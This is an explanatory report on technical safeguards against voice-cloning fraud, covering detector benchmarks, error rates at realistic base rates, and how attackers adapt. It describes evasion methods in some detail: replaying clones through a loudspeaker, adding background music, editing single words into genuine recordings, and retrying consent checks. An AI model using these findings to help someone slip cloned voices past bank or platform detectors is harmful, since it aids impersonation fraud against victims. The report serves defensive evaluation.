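# How well technical safeguards against voice-cloning misuse hold up against attackers who adapt

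## How voices are cloned and how a safeguard is tested

Voice cloning produces synthetic speech that sounds like a particular real person. Early speech synthesis systems stitched recorded fragments together, and the statistical models that followed in the 1990s sounded smoother but flat. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) traces the later improvement to neural networks. Google's WaveNet generated convincing waveforms in 2016, and by 2018 researchers could copy a new voice from seconds of audio without retraining the model. The technology is now used for dubbing, virtual assistants and helping people with speech impairments, but also for fraud. In 2019 a caller with the cloned voice of a parent company's chief executive got a British energy firm to transfer $243,000.

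Listeners are a weak defence against voice cloning. In one series of listening tests that Sun and colleagues review, participants judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly identified whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

Five technical safeguards matter most: inaudible noise that spoils a recording for cloning, a check that the speaker has consented, controls on the accounts of cloning-service users, watermarks in the generated audio, and detectors that score a recording as genuine or synthetic. Each works against some attackers, so the value of a test result depends on which attackers the testers considered and what they measured.

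### From a reference recording to a cloned voice

A typical cloning system starts from a short reference recording of the target. Three seconds is enough for Qwen3-TTS, a family of freely downloadable models from Alibaba's Qwen team (Qwen, 2026). A component called a speaker encoder compresses the recording into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that describes the voice and, ideally, not the words spoken. Developers train these encoders on speaker verification, the task of judging whether two recordings come from the same person.

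An acoustic model then takes the embedding and the text to be spoken and predicts acoustic features. These may be a mel-spectrogram, which is a chart of the sound's energy in each frequency band over time, or a string of codec tokens, which are entries in a learned dictionary of sound fragments. The last component, the vocoder, turns the features into an audible waveform.

Sun and colleagues point out that embeddings capture timbre better than rhythm or emotion, and that noisy or very short references degrade them. Newer systems partly work around these weaknesses. Qwen's models accept an embedding, but they can also continue from the reference recording and its transcript, which preserves the speaker's intonation better. Some Qwen models generate a mel-spectrogram first, while others decode tokens directly into sound and deliver their first audio after about a tenth of a second.

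Fish Audio (2026) goes further with Drama 3, an open-weight model (one whose parameters users can download and run themselves) from October 2026. It has no audio encoder, so the reference clip enters only as tokens, at about 21.5 frames per second with ten codes in each frame. Three seconds of speech become roughly 645 codes, and the model can use all of them while it generates. Using three reference clips instead of one raised the similarity between clone and target slightly, from 0.605 to 0.633 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Much protective noise targets the speaker encoder, but Drama 3 has no separate speaker encoder, so the noise would have to corrupt the tokens instead.

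The methods described so far are text-to-speech, which takes its words from typed or machine-written text. Voice conversion starts from speech and re-creates it with the same words in the target's voice. *X-VC* (2026) defines a "zero-shot" system as one that can do this for speakers who were absent from its training data. *De-AntiFake* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counts both text-to-speech and voice conversion as ways to clone a voice, and this report does too.

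The difference is large for a fraudster on the telephone, because a person using voice conversion can pause and answer questions as they arise while the software swaps the voice. This requires little hardware. *MeanVC* (2025) describes a converter that runs on a single processor core with a total delay of about 212 milliseconds, 160 of which are spent collecting the next slice of speech. Some of the caller's own way of speaking remains in the result, because conversion models reproduce the target's timbre more reliably than the target's accent.

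### Where each safeguard sits

An attacker planning a fraudulent call starts with recordings of the victim's voice. Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues (2026) note in *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* that politicians, influencers and voice actors have hours of speech online. Ordinary people who post videos also have some.

Speakers add protective noise to a recording before anyone uses it to clone their voice. In Fan and colleagues' notation, the speaker publishes x′ = x + δ, where x is the original recording and δ is a disturbance small enough that listeners still recognise the person. A cloning model M that works from x′ should then produce speech, M(x′), that neither human listeners nor speaker-verification software attributes to the victim. The noise does not protect recordings already in circulation without it.

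The next three safeguards are the responsibility of the provider, the company that offers cloning through a website or an API. Consent verification happens when a customer uploads a reference recording. Account controls apply throughout the customer's use of the service, from sign-up and payment to usage limits and suspension. The provider adds the watermark to the audio during or just after generation. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer avoids consent verification and account controls, and can usually leave out the watermark.

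Phone networks, conferencing software and online platforms routinely pass speech through codecs, denoisers and other enhancement models, as *CRAW* (2026) stresses, so a watermark must survive substantial damage even when nobody is trying to remove it.

A detector usually runs where the audio is received, such as at a bank's call centre or on a social platform. *Silence-the-Mimic* (2026) distinguishes detectors that look for artefacts left by synthesis from software that looks for a planted watermark. Artefact detectors are attractive because they need no cooperation from whoever made the clone, but without a planted pattern to find, they have little to detect when synthesis improves.

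A correct alarm doesn't prevent fraud if it comes after the recipient has transferred the money. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, propose measuring the time between a defence's intervention and the moment the recipient can complete the requested action. They also describe an attempted impersonation of a Ferrari executive that failed, without any audio analysis, when the recipient asked a question that only the real executive could answer.

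### Three attackers

It helps to fix three levels of attacker, defined by what they can do to a safeguard.

- The **plain user** takes a cloning service or program as offered and plays the result to the victim.
- The **blind editor** alters the audio without knowing what the safeguard looks for.
- The **optimiser** can query the safeguard, or has a copy or imitation of it, and uses its responses to steer changes until it fails.

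*AWARE* (2025), a paper on watermarking, describes a typical blind editor, who has no access to the detector's internals but may compress, filter or cut the audio, add noise to it, or replay it through a loudspeaker and record it again. When the safeguard is protective noise, the attacker edits the recording before cloning the voice rather than after. The attacker in Fan and colleagues' study doesn't know which protection the speaker used, but can tell from audible artefacts or a poor first clone that the recording is protected. The attacker then cleans the recording and tries again.

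Security researchers more often sort attackers by how much they know about the system. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), calls an attack white-box if the attacker knows the system fully, black-box if the attacker knows little or nothing about it, and gray-box in between. These labels don't match the three levels above, and "robust to black-box attacks" can mean three different things depending on the source. NIST's black-box attacker may still submit queries and read the answers, which is enough to optimise an attack. The black-box attacker in *AWARE* only edits the signal. In *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a thesis that covers the speech watermark AudioSeal, the black-box attacker has watermarked samples and uses them to train a substitute detector to practise on.

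The thesis also measured how much attackers gain from knowing the detector. An attacker with access to the real detector raised its error by around 80% while keeping the audio's score above 4 on PESQ, a standard measure of speech quality with a maximum of about 4.5. Attackers who had to use substitute detectors did worse, and the thesis concludes that the detector's parameters should stay secret.

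Results from ordinary clones can't be extrapolated to attackers who adapt, because a trial with ordinary clones estimates a safeguard's average failure rate over whatever clones the testers happened to collect. An attacker using an optimiser searches for the cases where the safeguard fails, and a safeguard that stops 99% of ordinary clones may still have many such cases that are easy to find. Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz (2025) argue in *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* that attackers seek out conditions that are sparsely covered in a detector's training data, so worst-case performance determines security.

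The best-known evidence comes mostly from outside audio. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen published defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. They define an adaptive attack as one designed for the particular defence it targets. Nearly all thirteen defences had withstood such attacks by their own developers. Tramèr and colleagues got past every one using existing tools, reducing accuracy substantially below what was originally reported. The original evaluations had often reused attacks built to beat earlier defences. A developer's own adaptive test is therefore better evidence than no adaptive test, but perhaps not by as much as one would hope.

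This result doesn't necessarily apply to voice safeguards. A consent check that involves a human reviewer works differently from an image classifier, and the thirteen defences were all claimed to withstand attackers with full knowledge of the system, which few fraudsters have. NIST describes white-box assumptions as very strong and black-box attacks as the most practical. But attacks spread easily, because once one skilled attacker packages a method as software, people without that skill can run it.

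Testers of speech detection have begun to include fake speech that has been optimised against detectors. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the international challenge of the same name, in which the people who contributed fake speech could query stand-in detectors and tune their synthesis systems against them, but had no access to the contestants' own detectors. The challenge therefore falls somewhere between a test with ordinary clones and a full attack on a known target.

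### Error rates, and what they hide

A detector gives each recording a score, and an operator picks a threshold above which the score counts as an alarm. Recall is the share of fakes that the detector catches, and the false alarm rate is the share of genuine recordings that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both.

Researchers often combine the two error rates into one figure, the equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of genuine recordings flagged. An EER of 5% means that, at some threshold, the detector misses 5% of the fakes and flags 5% of the genuine recordings. Testers need to know which recordings are fake to find that threshold, and a bank taking live calls doesn't have that information.

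The EER also treats both errors as equally important, which they rarely are. Wang and colleagues replaced it as the main measure in the detection track of ASVspoof 5 for a weighted cost. (Their vocabulary is a trap: "miss" there means a genuine recording rejected, and "false alarm" a fake let through.) In the terms used here, the cost is

β × false alarm rate + share of fakes missed,

where β is the cost of one false alarm relative to one missed fake, multiplied by the number of genuine recordings for every fake. The organisers assumed that a missed fake costs ten times as much as a false alarm and that 5% of recordings are fake. This gives β = 0.1 × 19 = 1.9. Keep the same costs but suppose one call in ten thousand is a clone, and β comes to about 1,000. A detector tuned for the first setting could be close to unusable in the second.

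Commercial products set their detection thresholds very differently. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a vendor's paper that ranks the vendor's own product first, gives figures from the independent Podonos leaderboard for rival products at their default settings. Corsound AI wrongly flagged 1.0% of real speech and missed 23.1% of synthetic speech. Reality Defender wrongly flagged 53.7% of real speech and missed 3.6% of synthetic speech.

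What such rates mean in use depends on the base rate, the share of all calls that really are clones. Take a million calls, 100 of them clones, and a detector that errs 1% of the time on each kind of call:

| | Clones | Genuine calls |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |
| Alarm | 99 | 9,999 |
| No alarm | 1 | 989,901 |

The detector, which a vendor could truthfully advertise as 99% accurate, catches 99 of the 100 clones. It also raises 9,999 false alarms, so about 1% of its 10,098 alarms are real.

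Even if the detector caught all 100 clones, only about 1% of its alarms would still be real. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alarms, so about half of all alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues show the same effect of base rates with a defence that stops 90% of attacks and disturbs 1% of legitimate interactions. When one interaction in a hundred is an attack, 47.6% of its interventions are justified. For the same defence, the figure falls to 8.3% at one attack in a thousand and 0.9% at one in ten thousand. They ask anyone who claims a figure such as "99% accurate" to report the generators, channel conditions, threshold and base rate behind it.

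How much harm these false alarms do depends on how the business responds to an alarm. Blocking ten thousand innocent callers to stop 99 criminals would be intolerable in most businesses, but a short callback before a large transfer might be acceptable. Checking only high-value requests also helps, because attacks are presumably more common among them. Real base rates are seldom known, and the one in ten thousand above is an illustration.

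An attacker who can retry is more likely to get past a safeguard. Suppose a consent check wrongly passes 5% of fraudulent attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance of getting through at least once in 20 tries is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and it is already better than even after 14 tries. Cutting the error rate to 1% lowers the chance in 20 tries to 18%, but an attacker who can make about 100 tries again has a chance of roughly 64%.

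Treating attempts as independent is a simplification that can overstate or understate the attacker's chances. If a check reliably recognises one program's output, the attacker gains nothing by submitting more of it. If the check returns a score or a reason for refusal, the attacker learns from each failure and needs fewer attempts than the formula suggests. A published pass rate for single attempts is therefore of little use unless one also knows how many attempts an account gets, how easily the same person can open another account, and what the system reveals when it refuses an attempt.

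## Whether detectors recognise voices from generators they have not seen

New voice-cloning models appear every few months, so a detector will be used on speech from generators that did not exist when its developers trained it. Researchers call the ability to recognise such speech "generalisation". Tests published in 2022 and 2025 found that openly available detectors generalised very poorly. The best commercial detectors have since improved a great deal, though far more on some kinds of audio than on others.

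### From waveform to verdict

A modern detector has a front end, which turns sound into a numerical description, and a classifier, which uses that description to label the recording real or fake. One widely used open example is W2V-AASIST, which Zhu, Guimarães and colleagues (2025) tested with *AUDDT*, their toolkit for running a detector on 31 datasets. W2V-AASIST uses the first four seconds of a recording and pads shorter recordings with silence.

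Its front end is a version of wav2vec 2.0, a network with about 300 million parameters. Convolutional layers turn the waveform into a sequence of short frames, and 24 transformer layers then refine the description of each frame using the frames around it. Its developers trained the network on 436,000 hours of unlabelled speech in 128 languages by hiding parts of each recording and having it pick out what belonged in the gaps. This taught it a lot about what speech sounds like but did not directly teach it to recognise fakes.

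The classifier, AASIST, turns the speech into a graph whose nodes represent stretches of time and bands of frequency. It learns from labelled examples which relations between the nodes separate genuine from synthetic speech. Developers usually adjust the front end on the same examples. The classifier outputs a score, and Zhu and colleagues' tests counted a score above 0.5 as "fake". Older detectors have no pretrained front end and learn everything from labelled recordings.

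Zhu and colleagues point out that the EER uses a different threshold for each test set, while a deployed detector needs one threshold for all the audio it receives. Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in *Speech DF Arena*, a public leaderboard that compares detectors on 14 test sets. The commercial detector Syntra had an average EER of 5.76% when each set had its own threshold, but 11.29% when all the sets shared one. Another commercial product, Whispeak, stayed at about 3% either way.

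A detector with a low equal error rate (EER) can still fail at the threshold chosen for it. The best entry in the 2024 ASVspoof 5 challenge had an EER of 2.59%, but it let every fake through at the threshold Wang and colleagues had derived from their assumed error costs, because its scores were on a different scale from the threshold. Rescaling the scores would solve this, but it requires labelled audio similar to what the detector will receive in use.

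### What detectors pick up

Much of what a detector reacts to seems to be residue from the last stage of synthesis, where software turns features or tokens into a waveform. Some of the clearest evidence comes from *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues, 2026), in which a vendor tested its own detector on genuine sentences in which editing software had replaced a single word. The detector caught between 31% and 37% of them, but it caught all of them when the whole file had also passed through the editing software's neural codec. The edits were the same in both cases, so the detector was reacting to the codec.

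Zhu and colleagues found something similar with W2V-AASIST. Two of their datasets contain genuine recordings that a vocoder has re-created, with the speaker and words unchanged. They count these as genuine speech, and by that standard the detector was right only 2% of the time on one dataset and 10% on the other.

This reliance on residue is a problem when the machinery changes. Until recently, most cloning systems ended with a vocoder, but many newer ones decode codec tokens instead. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Proxy-to-Wild Domain Gap in Deepfake Speech*, argue that this leaves fundamentally different artefacts. They took a detector of the W2V-AASIST type, trained on the 2019 ASVspoof data, and measured these error rates:

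- 0.12% on the test set that belongs with its training data
- 18.92% on speech from 17 codec-based generators
- 32.06% on speech from 40 other codec-based generators, many of them recent

A common remedy is to pass genuine speech through many codecs, which easily produces fakes for training. Chen and colleagues combined this with a front end already trained on a large and varied collection of fakes, and they randomly varied the features during training. The error rate fell to 3.00% on the 17 generators but was still 21.80% on the 40. Unfamiliar generators may not be the only reason for the higher rate. The second set also contains much longer recordings, which the researchers suspect are harder to classify, and it has only 1,366 fakes, taken mainly from demonstration pages and public repositories.

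Different detectors also fail on different generators. In *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models*, Singh, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 12,000 clips they made with three recent text-to-speech systems. A detector built on Whisper, a speech recognition model, did best on MeloTTS, with an EER of 17%, and worst on Maya1, with 36%. One built on wav2vec-style features did worst on MeloTTS, at 27%, and best on Dia2, at 7%. The researchers attribute the pattern to traces each design leaves, such as periodic high-frequency patterns in MeloTTS and rounding errors from Maya1's codec. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by isolating the traces. They work for UncovAI, a vendor whose own detector did nearly perfectly in the same study.

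A detector can also learn incidental features of its training data. Pauses at the start and end of clips are a known example, and Wang and colleagues trimmed them from the ASVspoof 5 evaluation recordings for this or a similar reason. A detector trained on a commercial provider's output might learn to recognise the provider's watermark.

### Tests on audio from the internet

For years, researchers judged detectors almost entirely on ASVspoof data, which came from about a hundred speakers recorded in a studio. In *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?*, Müller, Czempin and colleagues (2022) examined whether those results held for other audio. They rebuilt twelve detector designs, trained them on the 2019 ASVspoof data and tested them on 37.9 hours of audio of 58 celebrities and politicians, 17.2 hours of it fake.

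Error rates rose by about 200 to 1,000 percent. The equal error rate (EER) of the design that did best on the ASVspoof test set rose from 1.2% to 37%, and no design got below 33%. Many configurations scored above 50%, which is worse than guessing, because they tended to rate genuine speech as more fake than the fakes. Adding the rest of the ASVspoof data to the best model's training lowered its EER only from 33.9% to 33.1%, so the problem was the kind of data rather than the amount.

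These fakes came from clips openly presented as fake, in which public figures appear to read things they would never read. The clips were chosen because their labels were easy to trust, and they were not especially deceptive.

Detectors with pretrained front ends now generally do well on this test. Dowerah and colleagues ran several open detectors on the same celebrity recordings, and the best had EERs of about 7%, even though their labelled training data was the 2019 ASVspoof set. Whispeak had an EER of 1.26%. But the open detectors that did best on the celebrity recordings had EERs of 33% or more on a dataset of codec-based fakes. Pretraining on a huge range of genuine speech apparently helps detectors handle unfamiliar speakers and recording conditions much more than unfamiliar ways of generating sound.

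*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides a harder test. Its 56.5 hours of audio, in 42 languages, came from social media and from users of TrueMedia.org, a free service that checked suspicious media in 2024. People mostly submitted clips they could not judge themselves, so the collection is probably harder than a random sample of fakes.

The main measure was AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false alarm rate as the threshold changes. It equals the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen genuine recording. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Three open audio detectors had AUCs of 0.99 or 1.00 on their original test data. On the new recordings they had 0.43, 0.53 and 0.58, an average drop of 48%, which left them on average little better than guessing.

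Training on relevant examples restored most of the lost performance. Chandra and colleagues retrained the three models on 60% of the collection, and the models then reached AUCs between 0.88 and 0.92 on the rest. The best of eight commercial audio models reached 0.93, with 89% accuracy and 84% recall. The researchers infer that vendors' advantage may lie mainly in their training data, which is consistent with the small gap between the retrained open models and the best commercial one.

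The result for commercial detectors may overstate how well they perform. When no source could settle whether a clip was fake, the labellers marked it as fake only if they heard signs of synthesis and at least two commercial detectors agreed. Fakes that fooled the commercial detectors were therefore less likely to be labelled as fake in the test.

Background music would also help an attacker, because it lowered the retrained models' accuracy by about 18 percentage points and raised the share of fakes they missed by 26. People who make fakes for social media often add music anyway.

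### ASVspoof 5 and the fall in error rates

For ASVspoof 5, Wang and colleagues deliberately moved away from studio speech and drew on a collection of English audiobook readings by more than 4,000 volunteers, who recorded themselves on their own equipment. The evaluation set has 138,688 genuine recordings and 542,086 fakes, and none of its speakers appear in the training data.

The fakes come from 16 attacks, each a specific combination of synthesis and processing. The training and development sets use 16 different attacks. Some recordings are uncompressed. The rest, both genuine and fake, have passed through one of eleven compression or transmission conditions, including telephone codecs, MP3 and the neural codec EnCodec. Several attacks also add filters designed to fool detectors or speaker-verification software.

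About half of the 16 evaluation attacks are only partly unseen. The organisers list them as variants of systems in the development set, for instance the same synthesiser with a different vocoder or an added adversarial filter. The test is still much harder than its predecessors. AASIST without a pretrained front end did well on earlier editions but had an EER of 29.12% on this one.

The best entry limited to the organisers' data reduced this to 8.61%. The best entry allowed to use outside data and pretrained models reached 2.59%, and most of the strong entries in that group used a pretrained front end.

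Commercial products did not do as well at first. In Dowerah and colleagues' 2025 results, three of them had EERs between 9.92% and 16.29% on the ASVspoof 5 data. By November 2026 the same leaderboard looked very different, according to the figures that Selvarajan and colleagues took from it:

| Detector | Date of result | EER on ASVspoof 5 |
|---|---|---|
| AASIST baseline | 2024 | 29.12% |
| Best entry, organisers' data only | 2024 | 8.61% |
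| Best entry, outside data allowed | 2024 | 2.59% |
| Resemble AI | 2025 | 16.29% |
| Whispeak | 2025 | 9.92% |
| Hiya | 2026 | 0.79% |
| Whispeak, newer version | 2026 | 0.71% |
| Resemble AI, newer version | 2026 | 0.45% |
| Modulate | 2026 | 0.38% |
| Neural Defend | 2026 | 0.14% |

The last figure comes from Neural Defend's own measurement, not from the leaderboard. The leaderboard does not document whether it uses the complete evaluation set, so the ranking among the products below 1% means little. The change since 2025 is too large to be explained by an incomplete evaluation set.

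The cause is harder to tell. Vendors may have better models and more varied training data. But anyone can now download the ASVspoof 5 evaluation set with its labels, so vendors may also have trained their products on attacks that are meant to be unseen. Neural Defend states that it did no fine-tuning for any benchmark, which is reassuring but doesn't guarantee that its training data contained nothing similar.

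### Social media and partial fakes

Neural Defend's report is more informative than most vendors' publications because it includes unfavourable results. Selvarajan and colleagues ran one fixed version of the detector on the complete test sets of ten public benchmarks, which contain more than 5.6 million recordings. On ASVspoof 5, it missed 302 fakes and raised 219 false alarms.

The detector did much worse on ML-ITW, a dataset of 24,529 clips of 180 public figures in 14 languages, collected from seven social media platforms. The platforms compressed every clip, many clips include music or noise, and nobody knows which generators made the fakes. The detector's recall was 78.84%, its false alarm rate was 4.26%, and its EER was 11.05%. The best published academic result on the same clips was an EER of 27.65%.

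Recall varied a lot between languages. It was 97% for Spanish, 82.5% for English, 56.5% for Portuguese and 22.7% for Russian, though the Russian figure is based on 44 fakes.

Lowering the detection threshold would not recover many of the missed clips. Clips scoring above 0.5 count as fake, and half of the missed ones scored 0.007 or lower, so the detector classed them as genuine with high confidence. A threshold low enough to catch them would produce an unmanageable number of false alarms.

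Partial fakes are a separate weakness. In these, most of the recording is genuine and only a phrase or a word is synthetic. Selvarajan and colleagues used two datasets that suit the question. In LlamaPartialSpoof, a language model rewrites part of a sentence, and a cloning system speaks the new words in the original speaker's voice. PartialEdit contains the single-word replacements described above. Recall depended almost entirely on how much of the clip was synthetic:

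| Synthetic share of the clip | Recall, PartialEdit | Recall, LlamaPartialSpoof |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a tenth | 2.4% | 4.0% |
| A tenth to a quarter | 24.6% | 26.7% |
| A quarter to a half | 62.6% | 65.2% |
| Half or more | 92.8% | 95.1% |
| The whole clip | – | 99.97% |

The detector gives one verdict for a whole file, and in a partial fake the genuine part outweighs the fake part. On a third dataset, recall on partial fakes fell from 83% in clean audio to 56% in audio with both noise and echo.

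Selvarajan and colleagues recommend checking such recordings segment by segment, but every segment is another opportunity for a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of genuine four-second segments, and these errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of the 15 segments in a genuine one-minute recording is 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or about 14%.

How much partial fakes matter depends on the crime. A fraudster who uses voice conversion or plays text-to-speech over the phone produces entirely synthetic speech, but someone who wants to change "I did not agree" to "I did agree" in a recorded conversation needs to alter very little. A clean result from a detector of this kind is almost worthless as proof that a recording offered as evidence is unedited.

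### False alarms on genuine speech

Genuine speech increasingly passes through neural networks too, in noise removal and in some newer codecs. If detectors respond to the traces this processing leaves, they will label real people's speech as fake.

Zhu and colleagues tested this with genuine recordings that five speech enhancement systems had cleaned up. W2V-AASIST flagged 82% of the cleaned-up recordings as fake. Its accuracy was also only 56% and 60% on two datasets built with neural codecs, but these mix genuine and fake speech, so the figures do not give a false alarm rate. The detector's training data dates from 2019, and a current commercial product may do far better on enhanced speech. None of the commercial tests above isolate the effect of enhancement.

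Results are better for ordinary compression. On ASVspoof 5, Neural Defend's detector wrongly flagged at most about 0.35% of genuine recordings in any of the twelve conditions, including telephone codecs and EnCodec.

Its false-alarm rate varied elsewhere. It flagged 12.8% of genuine clips from the video platform Bilibili and 22.3% of genuine Polish speech in one dataset, but 4.4% or less in that dataset's seven other languages. An overall average would hide these differences, which would matter to a bank with Polish-speaking customers that was considering buying the detector.

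Researchers also disagree about what counts as a false alarm. When software re-creates a genuine recording without changing the speaker or the words, Zhu and colleagues label the result as genuine, while several of the benchmarks in Neural Defend's report label it as fake. This affects the report's headline figure, that the detector caught 99.60% of 4.8 million wholly synthetic recordings. More than half of these are genuine recordings that a vocoder has re-created, and Zhu and colleagues would have counted each detection of one as an error. The detector did as well or better on actual text-to-speech, missing only 11 of about 256,000 clips in one dataset, so the headline figure is not misleading about its ability to catch clones. But the figure partly reflects the same sensitivity that could lead the detector to flag a customer with a noise-removing headset.

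ASVspoof 5 labels genuine speech as genuine after it has passed through the neural codec EnCodec, and the detector's output matched that label in 99.67% of cases. Another benchmark labels genuine speech as fake after it has passed through any of 31 neural codecs, and the detector's output matched that label in 98.63% of cases. The detector could hardly match both sets of labels if it relied only on whether speech carried traces of a neural codec. It may distinguish one codec from another, or it may partly recognise which collection of recordings the speech came from. The second possibility would be worrying because that cue would be missing in real calls.

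### How close the problem is to solved

The best case for optimism is the leaderboard run by the company Podonos. Its fakes come from about 25 current generators, including commercial services. Podonos keeps the labels secret and does not publish the full list of generators, so vendors can't easily tune a product to the test. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* reports that two of eight systems had an accuracy of at least 95% in May 2026. By the end of October, 13 of 28 did, and the leading system's error rate had fallen from 1.95% to 0.07%.

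Nine of the eleven downloadable detectors on the same leaderboard had accuracies between 48% and 63%, where guessing would give 50%. So anyone who can't pay for a commercial detector, or can't send private audio to one, has much weaker protection.

However, the test is easy in some respects. It has 4,524 short English clips, and all the genuine ones come from three public collections of read speech that researchers have used for years. A detector trained on those collections has an advantage on the genuine clips, which make up half of the test. Vendors submit their own predictions and see the score before deciding whether to publish it, so poor results may never appear. Podonos has prepared versions of the clips that simulate telephone lines, but it had published no results for them by the end of October.

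Pessimists argue that benchmarks lag behind real audio. Of the 31 datasets that Zhu and colleagues reviewed, only about a tenth contain speech collected outside a studio, and fewer than a quarter systematically include disturbances such as telephone compression. Datasets also go out of date quickly. All ten public benchmarks that Neural Defend used are older than Drama 3, the open-weight cloning model from October 2026.

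The best commercial detectors now make very few errors, across many generators and several languages, when the speech is entirely synthetic and reaches them in fairly clean form. Open detectors' accuracy fell sharply on 2024 recordings, but it would be wrong to keep citing that result as if it described these products. On clips that have circulated on social media, the detector with the best published result still misses about one fake in five.

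Detection of fraudulent phone calls probably lies closer to the favourable end, because the speech is wholly synthetic and telephone codecs did little harm on ASVspoof 5. But those recordings were of people reading audiobooks aloud, whereas callers interrupt, mumble and stand next to traffic. Even with the excellent ASVspoof 5 error rates, most of a bank's alarms would be false. If 100 of a million calls were clones, as before, a detector with Neural Defend's false alarm rate of 0.16% would catch essentially all the clones but also flag about 1,600 genuine callers, so roughly 6% of its alarms would be real. That is six times the share for the detector with 1% error rates, and high enough to justify a callback but not to block a customer.

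If vendors' advantage comes mostly from training data, as Chandra and colleagues suspect, a good score partly reflects how quickly a vendor collects samples from each new generator. Fast collection may be just as useful to a buyer as true generalisation, except in the period between a generator's release and the detector's next update. The results on Chen and colleagues' 40 generators suggest that buyers could be considerably exposed during that period, but nobody has published a measurement of this for the leading commercial products.

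All of these error rates also depend on the attacker doing little or nothing to avoid detection. ASVspoof 5 includes some adversarial filters, and Neural Defend's detector caught the fakes that used them, but those filters were fixed in advance and not designed to evade that detector. Selvarajan and colleagues tested clones replayed through a loudspeaker, which were much harder to detect, but they state that they did not measure resistance to an attacker who adapts to the detector.

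## What happens when attackers aim at the detector

The simplest attack is to play a cloned voice through a loudspeaker and record the result, which takes no skill or knowledge of the detector. More skilled attackers can use the detector's scores to search for audio that passes as genuine, or train a filter or part of a speech generator against a copy of the detector. All of these methods have reduced detectors' accuracy, and retraining has recovered some of the loss.

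### Replay

Replay changes a recording in roughly the way a filter does. If x is the clone, the new recording is approximately

y = h * x + n,

where n is background noise and * stands for convolution, which adds delayed and rescaled copies of the sound to itself. The room impulse response, h, describes those copies, and it depends on the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone. People hear speech in echoing rooms every day and barely notice, but the same process can blur the fine residue of synthesis that detectors rely on.

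Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, measured how playing audio through a loudspeaker and re-recording it affects detection, using 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone. Their dataset, ReplayDF, has about 52,000 recordings in six languages, half of them genuine and half generated by four text-to-speech models. All six open detectors they tested did worse on the replayed versions than on the originals. They then retrained the best design, W2V2-AASIST, on five different datasets. The most accurate of the retrained detectors had an equal error rate (EER) of 4.7% on the original files and 18.2% on the replayed ones.

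Almost all of the drop in performance was in recall. The table shows the share of recordings this detector classified correctly, including after the round of retraining described below.

| Source of the speech | Original | Replayed | Replayed, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bark | 82.6% | 40.7% | 56.9% |
| VITS | 82.2% | 53.4% | 65.8% |
| XTTS v1.1 | 100% | 66.3% | 76.2% |
| XTTS v2 | 100% | 59.4% | 73.6% |
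| Genuine speakers | 98.3% | 97.7% | 98.6% |

When the researchers added artificial noise to the original files instead of replaying them, detection rates changed by about three percentage points at most, so noise alone doesn't explain the drop. They suspect that convolution removes the artefacts the detector needs.

Replay lowers sound quality somewhat, and detection tended to fail most on the recordings that sounded worst. The correlation between detection accuracy and listeners' quality ratings was 0.42. The loss of quality probably matters less on the telephone, where people expect poor sound, than in a video supposedly recorded in a studio.

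For the retraining, the researchers altered the training data with room impulse responses measured in their own recording set-ups. The EER on replayed audio fell from 18.2% to 11.0%. The lower figure may still be optimistic, because the impulse responses came from the same rooms and equipment as the test recordings, and a defender doesn't know the acoustics of an attacker's room.

Commercial detectors have improved so much since 2025 that one might expect them to cope better. The best evidence comes from EchoFake, a dataset that Zhang, Huang and Ren (2025), in *EchoFake*, built from more than 13,000 speakers and 11 voice-cloning systems. They replayed about half of the genuine clips and half of the clones in the training data, using several devices, rooms and distances. In November 2026, Selvarajan and colleagues published results on this dataset for Neural Defend's detector, which makes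 almost no errors on clean benchmarks:

| | Original audio | Replayed audio |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes caught | 99.84% | 57.62% |
| Genuine speech passed | 99.94% | 99.37% |
| EER | 0.15% | 16.29% |

Replayed fakes accounted for 3,345 of the 3,358 fakes the detector missed. Recall on replayed fakes varied with the recording equipment and fell to 38% for one type of microphone. The detector also missed a larger share of fakes from newer, more natural-sounding generators than from an older one.

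In the earlier example of a million calls, 100 of them clones, this detector would catch about 58 of the clones instead of nearly all if the fraudsters replayed every one. It would still flag about 1,600 genuine callers, so the share of flagged calls that are clones would drop from about 6% to 3.5%.

Many fraudsters would replay their clones without meaning to evade detection, because the easiest way to play a clone into a call is to hold a phone next to a computer's loudspeaker. In the terms used earlier, these attackers are hardly more than plain users. Feeding the clone into a calling program digitally avoids the loudspeaker and makes the clone easier to detect.

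#### Training detectors on replayed speech

Training on replays works very well under familiar conditions but much less well under new ones. Zhang and colleagues trained a wav2vec-based detector on their own data. Its EER was 0.27% with devices, rooms and cloning systems from its training data, and 11.86% with new speakers, cloning systems and replay conditions.

*ReplayFactor* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reduced the second figure to 3.05%. Its detector separately predicts whether a person or a machine produced the speech and whether someone replayed it. For the replay prediction, it also uses a description of the sound that preserves details such as lost high frequencies, which differ between loudspeakers. For each prediction, training pushes clips with the same answer towards similar internal descriptions, even if they differ in other ways.

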